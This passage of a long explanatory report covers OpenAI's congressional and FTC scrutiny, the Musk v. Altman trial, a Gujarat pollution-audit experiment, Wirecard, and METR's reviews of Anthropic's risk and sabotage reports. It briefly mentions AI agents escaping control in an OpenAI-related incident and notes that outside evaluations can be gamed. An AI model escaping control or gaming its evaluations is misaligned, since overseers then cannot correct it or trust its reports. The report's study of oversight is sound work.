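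A chief executive can have an innocent reason to stay away. The day before the hearing, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Lawyers often advise clients facing a lawsuit to say as little as possible, since the other side can quote anything they say. But the suit may force OpenAI to hand over records if it proceeds far enough.

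### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel a company to answer without a vote in Congress. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. It can use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew internally.

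OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The demand arrived on the day Anthropic was pitching its planned share listing to investors. Unlike many witnesses invited by Congress, the company couldn't choose a convenient time.

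A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Whoever produces the documents must certify under oath that the response is complete, and executives testify under oath. The company still searches its own files, but the FTC decides what to ask for, and hiding a document is a crime. These records are therefore better evidence than a report the company chose to publish, though not as good as logs an outsider collects directly.

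The FTC also has less to prove than a prosecutor in a perjury case. To establish deception, it must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but not that anyone knew the claim was false. Even a literally true statement can count as deceptive. The FTC's rule concerns what companies tell customers, but a similar rule for Senate testimony would have put more pressure on Altman to mention the Y Combinator fund.

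The penalties are weaker because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It must first obtain an order against the company and can then seek fines of more than $50,000 for each violation of the order.

The investigation may not inform the public soon, because the FTC keeps the documents it collects confidential. The agency can share them with a congressional committee that requests them, after notifying the company. Hawley's subcommittee could learn more about the incidents from the FTC than from OpenAI, but only if the FTC pursues the case seriously. The president appoints the FTC's leaders.

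### What a false answer would have cost

The senators had only Altman's sworn testimony about whether he owned equity in OpenAI. If he had secretly owned a large direct stake, they would have taken advice on regulation from someone with a hidden interest in it, and he could have gone to prison for perjury. The harm to policy would probably have been small, because Congress didn't pass the licensing law he recommended. His actual answer was misleading at worst, and the main consequence for him was an uncomfortable cross-examination three years later.

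Members of Congress had OpenAI's statements and its own report about the agents, along with findings from Hugging Face, outside investigators and reporters. Those outside findings cover only the incidents that someone outside OpenAI noticed. If OpenAI's account was incomplete, the owners of other systems might not know to look for damage, and lawmakers would underestimate how often agents escape control.

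A provable lie to Hawley's subcommittee could be a crime, but if OpenAI ignored his letter, it would face little more than bad publicity. By the earlier calculation, a company with something to hide does best to say nothing, because exposure would hurt it much more if it had lied. A subpoena would change that, and so would a legal duty to report every such incident by a fixed deadline.

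## The 2026 press investigation of Altman and the Musk v. Altman trial

In the spring of 2026, reporters and then lawyers examined Altman's honesty far more closely than any senator had. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of him in The New Yorker in early April. Three weeks later, Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI reached a jury in Oakland, California. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI.

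The reporters couldn't compel anyone to talk, but they could spend more than a year persuading people and could offer them anonymity. The lawyers' power to demand records and question witnesses under oath was limited to matters relevant to Musk's claims.

### The New Yorker investigation

Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and drew on hundreds of pages of internal records, according to Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI's Future*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the records included the memos behind Altman's 2023 dismissal and other memos by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. The two reporters also interviewed Altman several times.

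They told the magazine's editor, David Remnick, that they had found "not one smoking gun" but many smaller episodes that added up to a pattern. They described several of them in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*:

- Altman accused Amodei and his sister, who both worked at OpenAI, of plotting against him, and named another executive as his source. When that executive denied it, Altman denied having named him, according to someone who was there.
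- People alleged that he had concealed some of his financial interests and misled directors and executives about the safety testing a product needed.
- In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Altman publicly supported Anthropic while he negotiated to replace it.
- Years earlier, OpenAI's leaders had discussed selling artificial general intelligence to the highest bidder among the United States, China and Russia. OpenAI said this was one of many ideas it had considered, and nothing came of it.

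Altman didn't deny everything. Farrow said Altman talked about having had problems of this kind, traced them to a wish to please people, and said he had changed. He also defended some of his shifts as responses to new circumstances. Days after the article appeared, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. In a blog post, he called the article "incendiary" but also wrote, "I am not proud of being conflict averse," according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman's weekend*. Conflict aversion explains why he might tell two people different things, but by admitting to it he didn't concede that he meant to deceive either of them.

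### Documents and opinions of character

The evidence for these allegations varies in strength. Anyone can compare Altman's public support for Anthropic with the Pentagon deal that followed. The claim about safety testing resembles the episode in which Toner asked for the records and found they didn't match what Altman had said. The story about Amodei depends on the memories of the people in the room, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival.

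The harshest descriptions of Altman are opinions. Some former colleagues called him a "pathological liar", and several sources used the word "sociopath" unprompted. NonZero Newsletter wrote of "tons of anonymous attestations" to his duplicity. The colleagues and sources knew him, so their opinions carry some weight, but readers can't check an anonymous opinion or find out whether the person had a grudge.

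The reporters' work shows why the number of people who repeat a claim is poor evidence for it. While researching the article, they kept hearing lurid rumors about Altman's private life, which many people in the industry treated as common knowledge. Farrow spent months checking the rumors and found no evidence for them. He said that Altman's rivals were spreading them, including intermediaries of Musk, some of whom Musk paid. Farrow also said that Altman seemed fairly sincere when they discussed the rumors, but Farrow didn't have to rely on that impression because he had investigated.

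According to the summary in Stranger Than's *The world needs adversarial journalism now more than ever*, the investigation also reported that WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, produced no written report and briefed directors only orally. If so, a director who joins the board now has no findings to read. The board can avoid this next time by asking for a written report, whatever it thinks of Altman's character.

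Farrow came to think that Altman usually believes what he says when he says it. A former board member told the reporters much the same. If they are right, knowing he was sincere wouldn't help the people relying on him, because his statements to them would still conflict. Overseers would do better to write down what he told each of them and compare the records.

### What Musk had to prove

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning the nonprofit he had funded into a business to enrich themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. His lawsuit originally included fraud claims, which would have required him to prove that the defendants had knowingly deceived him. He dropped those claims days before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). His stated reason was to streamline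 the case (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI*).

Musk's main remaining claim was breach of charitable trust. He had to show that he gave the money for a specific purpose, which creates a trust, and that the defendants used it for something else. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease would create a trust, but a general gift to the hospital would not. The other claim against Altman and Brockman was unjust enrichment.

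Musk also had to sue within the time limits, which were three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed the case on 5 August 2024. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) explains that the breach of trust claim failed if Musk knew, or should have known, before August 2021 that he could bring it. For unjust enrichment, the cutoff was August 2022.

None of this required the jury to decide whether Altman was honest. But the founders had never signed a contract setting out the terms of Musk's gifts, so much depended on what they had told one another in conversations and emails. The reporter wrote in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), "I can't say there's been a smoking-gun document." In the second week, Gonzalez Rogers said that the trial, like many others, "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

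Both sides presented the case to jurors as a question of who was honest. In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer, Molo, told them about Altman, "If you don't believe him, they cannot win." OpenAI's lawyer urged them to ask, "Who's telling the truth?", according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. Molo was wrong about the law, because jurors could disbelieve everything Altman said and still find that Musk had sued too late.

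### Eight witnesses against Altman

Molo began his cross-examination on 12 May by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed so. When Molo pressed him, Altman replied, "I'll just amend my answer to yes," according to Futurism. Molo asked whether he always told the truth, and Altman said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

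These questions could hardly have produced useful evidence, because an honest person would admit to having lied at some point and a practiced liar would know to say the same. Molo's questions also contained accusations, and at one point the judge reminded jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

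Molo cited comments by eight witnesses who said that Altman had misled or lied to others, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. Musk was one of the eight, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) names Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as four others. Altman said he disagreed with their assessments.

The eight witnesses provided fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence. Musk was the plaintiff. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had all voted to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever had taken most of his material from Murati. Her testimony therefore mattered most. In a video deposition, a lawyer asked Murati whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had thought Altman was honest. She paused for a long time and said, "Not always." She added that he had undermined her work and set other executives against one another.

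Murati's words are better evidence than the pause that reporters noted. She had signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, but she supported the directors' accusation under oath, where lying could have led to a perjury charge.

Other witnesses defended Altman's honesty. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. But Altman could still have misled others, and Achiam works for him. The board's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent a note detailing them before the board updated its policy. Taylor's testimony is more useful because someone can check the note against Altman's investments.

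### The attacks on Musk's honesty

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, argued that Musk had sued out of jealousy and to damage a competitor. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman testified that in 2017 Musk had demanded control of a proposed for-profit company and said it would be temporary, but wouldn't sign a contract saying so. Altman said he hadn't believed Musk.

Musk was often combative on the stand. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he told Savitt his questions were "designed to trick me essentially". An irritated witness may be lying or may just dislike the lawyer. Cai and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Musk also gave no unqualified yes when asked if he was completely trustworthy. Molo brought this up himself in his closing argument, presumably to suggest that Musk was more candid than Altman, but jurors could just as easily have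 taken it as an admission that Musk was not completely trustworthy.

### Emails, private notes and a tweet

The most informative evidence came from before anyone was preparing for a trial. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a January ruling, sets out much of it. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman emailed the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance.

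In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he and Sutskever wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social mission. He also wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say, correctly, that "we weren't honest with him in the end".

Brockman had no reason to lie in notes to himself, so they are strong evidence of what he thought. They don't show what Altman thought when he sent his email. They also don't prove that Brockman had lied, because someone may write such things while still deciding what to do, and OpenAI didn't create its for-profit subsidiary until 2019.

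Other records favor Altman. He sent Musk a draft of the for-profit's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap on investors' profits, or had told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all of the nonprofit's assets into the new company.

One exchange of texts supported Molo's accusation in a way his general questions hadn't. Musk had called Microsoft's $10 billion investment a "bait and switch", and Altman had replied, "I agree it feels bad." Altman testified that he had only been trying to calm Musk down. That may well be true, but it would mean he had told Musk what Musk wanted to hear, which is close to what Molo was accusing him of.

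### A verdict about dates

The verdict form had eight questions, beginning with whether Musk had sued too late, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May the nine jurors agreed unanimously, in less than two hours, that he had sued too late on both claims against Altman and Brockman. Under the form's instructions, they were then to skip the questions about who had done what, as Exlitem's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* describes. The claim against Microsoft failed as well.

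The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion. She adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it.

The two sides disagreed about what the decision meant. Savitt called it "substantive" and said the jury had found that Musk told "stories, not facts", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo pointed out that nobody had ruled on the breach of trust. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to 560 The Answer's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*.

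Savitt was partly right, because the jury rejected Musk's argument that he had sued in time. Musk had testified that Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 hadn't troubled him and that only the third, in 2023, showed him that the founders had betrayed the charity. But the jury could reject his argument without thinking he had lied, since a claim also expired if he should have known earlier. Nobody ruled on whether Altman or Musk was truthful, whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it.

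Courts do sometimes decide whether a leader's statement was false. A separate jury found that Musk had defrauded Twitter's investors in 2022, when he cast doubt on his purchase of the company. The judge said it was "readily apparent" that he was liable for two false statements that mattered to investors (Law360, *Musk Fights Uphill To Toss Fraud Verdict Of Twitter Buyout*). The damages could reach $2.6 billion (Stan, 2026, *Judge upholds Musk Twitter investor fraud verdict*). Musk appealed in November (The News International, 2026, *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court*). The investors had sued over particular public statements, so the jury had to decide whether they were false. In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk had dropped the claims that would have raised a similar question about Altman and Brockman.

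### What remains on the record

| | New Yorker investigation | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave evidence | More than 100, many of them anonymous | More than 20 named witnesses |
| Who tested it | Reporters and fact-checkers, in private | Opposing lawyers, in public |
| Risk to someone who lied | Small, especially for anonymous sources | Prosecution for perjury |
| Documents | What insiders were willing to share | What each side had to hand over |
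| What outsiders can check | Quotations and descriptions in the article | Exhibits and transcripts |
| Finding on Altman's honesty | A pattern, according to many colleagues | None |

Judge Gonzalez Rogers arranged for the trial to leave outsiders with more to check. Her *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. From 4 May the court also streamed live audio.

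People are still using the trial exhibits. In July Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted an email that Altman had sent OpenAI's board in October 2022. Altman proposed releasing an open model that could run on ordinary computers, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Anyone can now compare OpenAI's explanations for releasing open models with what Altman told his directors in private, which is more useful than knowing that he sounded confident on 12 May.

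The exhibits may also matter to investors as OpenAI prepares to list its shares. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer, told Reuters that the company had won, but the worst evidence about its governance was now permanently public.

### Does reporting on character crowd out rules?

Some critics think the attention to Altman's personality is a distraction. *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the New Yorker article for containing little new and for making its real news a backdrop to a story about Altman and his dismissal. The journalist Peter Kafka asked what kind of oversight should exist "if the real problem is structural, not just personal", according to Noice's episode notes for *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Sam Altman's Trust Problem*.

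The critics have a good case. Replacing Altman with a scrupulously honest chief executive would leave OpenAI's directors just as dependent on what the chief executive told them. Stories about character also attract planted rumors. Farrow said the baseless claims about Altman's private life had obscured the better-founded criticism. A reader who has decided that Altman is a liar, or the victim of a smear, may also lose interest in how OpenAI approves its models.

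The best reply is that reporting on Altman's character brought out documents. People gave Farrow and Marantz memos and private accounts because they thought the public should know what Altman was like. Few would have taken the risk of sharing them for an article about board procedure. Farrow also told Katie Couric that the larger problem was economic incentives combined with weak oversight, so he did not ignore the structure.

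The reply works less well for the trial. Brockman's notes came out because Musk sued over what the founders had promised and the defendants had to hand over their records. The notes would have come out even if nobody had cared about Altman's personality. But the records about the 2023 dismissal had less to do with Musk's donations, and his lawyers used them mainly to attack Altman's credibility.

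Reporting on character therefore helps most when it leads to a record or a rule. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of Altman, used the article to argue for outside review of Altman's decisions. But the case for review doesn't depend on Altman being dishonest, and basing it on his character makes it easy to drop once someone more trusted takes over.

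### If the claims were false

The New Yorker's claims rested on internal records that Altman hadn't selected and on sources who were often anonymous. If an allegation was false, the article unfairly damaged Altman's reputation shortly before a trial and a share listing. He could sue for defamation, but as a public figure he would have to prove under US law that the magazine knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A source who misled the reporters would probably face no penalty.

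Altman's testimony that he is honest rested on his own word. A prosecutor could hardly charge him with perjury for it, because he was testifying about what he believed about himself.

When Altman gave Musk his assurance in 2017, Musk also had only Altman's word for it, and Brockman's notes came to light only through the lawsuit. If the assurance was false, Musk may have kept supporting OpenAI on a false belief. Musk paid nearly $10 million of its rent after leaving the board in 2018. In the lawsuit, he wanted $150 billion for charity, Altman's removal and an end to the for-profit structure, but he lost the chance to seek these penalties by waiting too long. He had complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, and he sued almost four years later.

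## An experiment that made auditors more truthful: pollution checks in Gujarat

If outside auditors checked AI companies, directors and senators would have to trust the auditor about safety instead of the chief executive, and an auditor can also lie or not look very hard. Some of the best evidence on what makes auditors truthful comes from checks on factories' air and water pollution in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 2009 and 2010, four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the terms on which auditors worked at about half of 473 factories, leaving the old system in place at the rest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

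### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections weren't controlling pollution. Each year, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

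The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate. But each factory still chose and paid its auditor, so a firm known for leniency could expect more business.

A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the court to scrap the audits because the regulator wasn't following up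 on them.

### Readings just under the limit

To find out what the factories really emitted, the economists hired engineering colleges to remeasure the same pollutants at the same places. At the factories under the old system, the colleges did this near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors.

The legal limit for soot and dust from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of factories had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

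The colleges' readings did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' did. They would have if factories had saved money by cleaning up just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most factories could meet. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors did, so some auditors had made clean factories look dirtier than they were, presumably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

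### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues changed the system for the reform group in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. It could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
- They paid auditors from a central pool rather than letting the factory pay. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the cost of measuring and left a small profit.
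- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The economists compared each auditor's readings with the colleges', put the differences for all the pollutants on a common scale and averaged them. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

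Auditors in the reform group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit.

| | Old system | Reform group |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between auditors and colleges in the share of all readings within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

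The 39% shows that some auditors were still shading their reports.

Some audit firms (15 of the 34 in the second year) worked for both groups of factories at the same time. These firms reported more violations at the reform group's factories than at the others. A regulator trying to identify the honest firms would have learned little, because the same firm was more honest under one set of terms than under the other.

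### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reform group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the fall as 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

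The average also depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were real.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. The regulator was also most likely to threaten these factories with closure or loss of power. It did so less than 10% of the time when a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when a factory was at more than ten times the limit. In terms of the earlier calculation, truthful audits raised the chance of exposure for every factory in the reform group, but only the worst polluters stood to lose enough to change their behavior.

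### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the economists introduced them as a package. With only 473 factories, they couldn't have tested each one separately and got a clear result.

The higher fee alone probably didn't make auditors much more truthful. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements raised an auditor's costs by 26,000 rupees, while the new fee was 21,000 rupees higher than the old average. An average auditor could have earned more by taking the new fee and continuing to invent readings.

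There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution in the reform group jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But all the auditors in the group became eligible for it at once, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the jump. The evidence on re-measurement is more tentative. After a college had re-measured one of their clients, auditors became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realized those factories could be re-measured too.

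The parts of the reform also seem to depend on one another. A factory can bribe its assigned auditor if nobody re-measures the pollution, and lenient firms still get more work if factories choose their auditors, even with occasional checks of their readings.

Gujarat has since adopted only some of the package. From 2015, software assigned auditors at random across the state, and factories paid a fixed fee. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which helped fund the trial, found that on-site re-measurement still hadn't begun and that officials were checking the reports themselves. The trial doesn't show whether the reform works without re-measurement. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave auditors' fees to later guidelines.

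### Wirecard and the missing €1.9 billion

Gujarat's auditors were small firms in a highly competitive market. A large firm has a reputation to protect, which should make it more careful, but Duflo and colleagues doubted that reputation was enough without supervision. The German payments company Wirecard is a good test because EY, one of the world's four biggest accounting firms, approved its accounts for years.

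Wirecard said that much of its business ran through partner companies in countries where it had no license, and that it kept large sums in trust accounts as security for those partners. In 2019 the Financial Times, drawing on internal documents and whistleblowers, reported that three obscure partners had supplied almost all of Wirecard's profits. It also questioned how the company counted its cash. That October, Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees its managers, hired another big accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate.

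According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), Wirecard's books for 2016 to 2018 showed about €1 billion of payments into the trust accounts. KPMG received no bank statements for these payments, only letters from the trustee confirming the balances, and the trustee had stopped answering Wirecard's inquiries. Nearly all the documents Wirecard gave KPMG were electronic copies, which KPMG couldn't authenticate. KPMG did see what appeared to be letters from two banks confirming the balances at the end of 2019, but it wouldn't vouch for them until the banks' central offices had replied directly. It concluded that it couldn't say whether the revenue from these partners existed.

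On the day Wirecard received KPMG's report, it announced in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of forged accounts. Days later it argued in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the revenue had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". That may have been true, but if so, it reflects poorly on the annual audits.

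In June two Asian banks told EY that they couldn't find the accounts that were supposed to hold €1.9 billion (Fortune, 2020). Wirecard then admitted that the money probably didn't exist (Accountancy Age, *EY's Wirecard audit exposes potential fraud*, 2020). Its shares lost 71% of their value in two days, and the company soon became insolvent.

Reporters and whistleblowers raised the alarm, KPMG established that the proof was missing, and EY finally got the answer from the banks. EY said it had faced "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud" involving several parties around the world (DW's *Wirecard committed 'elaborate fraud' say auditors*). Forgers can fool careful people, but these forgeries worked only while auditors accepted papers that had come through Wirecard or its associates. Before 2019 the money was supposedly at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, which later said that neither Wirecard nor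 its trustee had ever held such an account there, according to Fortune (2020).

Nobody has shown that EY went easy on Wirecard to keep its business. Wirecard was also KPMG's client, and KPMG still delivered a damaging report, though its task was different from EY's. KPMG had to investigate specific accusations and trace transactions back to their source. One case can't settle how much payment matters, but this one shows that a truthful auditor can pass on a lie by relying on evidence the company controls.

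### What carries over to AI

AI companies generally choose their own evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and avoid depending too heavily on one client's fees. They also note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat already had qualifications, time limits and penalties for false reports before the trial, and its auditors misreported anyway. Having a regulator or an independent fund assign and pay the auditors would be a stronger safeguard.

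Random assignment would be harder in AI, where there are only a handful of developers and few teams able to audit them. An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases.

Re-measurement would partly work for AI audits too. If a developer keeps a copy of the exact version that an auditor tested, a second team can rerun a random sample of the tests, which would expose an auditor who invented results or copied the company's. Auditors can also apply the lesson of Wirecard and check claims at the source. If a company says how much computing power it spent on safety tests, for example, they could ask the cloud provider for the usage records. But the provider may not be neutral, since it may have a stake in the company, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

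But the colleges in Gujarat could settle who was right because they used the same methods as the auditors and compared the results with a fixed legal limit. There is no agreed scale for how dangerous an AI model is. Two honest teams may disagree about whether a model can help with a cyberattack because one is better at drawing out its abilities, so a gap between their results wouldn't show whether anyone had cheated. An accuracy bonus could do harm, since the safest way for an auditor to match the team rechecking its work would be to run the same easy tests.

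Gujarat's experience also suggests that a voluntary system would miss developers with dangerous models. About 30% of the factories filed no audit in a given year, although the law threatened them with closure, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty factories were avoiding audits under the old system. Developers with dangerous models have a similar reason to decline an audit that nobody can require. And if nobody has to act on a bad result, even a truthful audit may have as little effect on a developer's behavior as it had on factories slightly over the limit.

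## Outside evaluators at AI companies: METR's reviews of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which had let it into the company as an evaluator. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

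The pace matters because AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities before safety work or legislation catches up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup, which Cotra (2026) summarizes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen what Anthropic withheld from the public.

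### A public and a private version of the same claim

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports assessing how dangerous its models are. In the August report, it disclosed that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It added that AI made research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

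METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

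The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it would be unfair to call it a lie. But readers could easily have concluded that the company was safely below its threshold, when it thought it might have passed it. Altman's answer to Senator Kennedy about his equity had the same weakness, because it was accurate but incomplete. METR found the gap by reading both versions, and watching Anthropic's leaders closely wouldn't have exposed it.

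In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Earlier reviews

METR had by then been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued in its report that two of its models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and it shared drafts with and without redactions for the review. METR acknowledged that its review practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game them. In March 2026 METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a newer model,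 again after seeing an unredacted version of Anthropic's report.

The review in May was harsher. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the lack of detail in the questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. Sincere employees can therefore give a company false information about its own speed.

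The February report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic kept private, such as its internal tests of research ability. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had seen some of this evidence through other projects but had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

In all of these reviews METR checked an argument that Anthropic had written. In August it started work on an estimate of its own.

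### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this was the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, which comes to roughly half a year of work for one person. The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

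METR called this access "unprecedented", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). It included Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. For the unreleased models, METR seems to have relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

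The main measure was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one number. The research group Epoch AI devised the original index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR found that Anthropic's version rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
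| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
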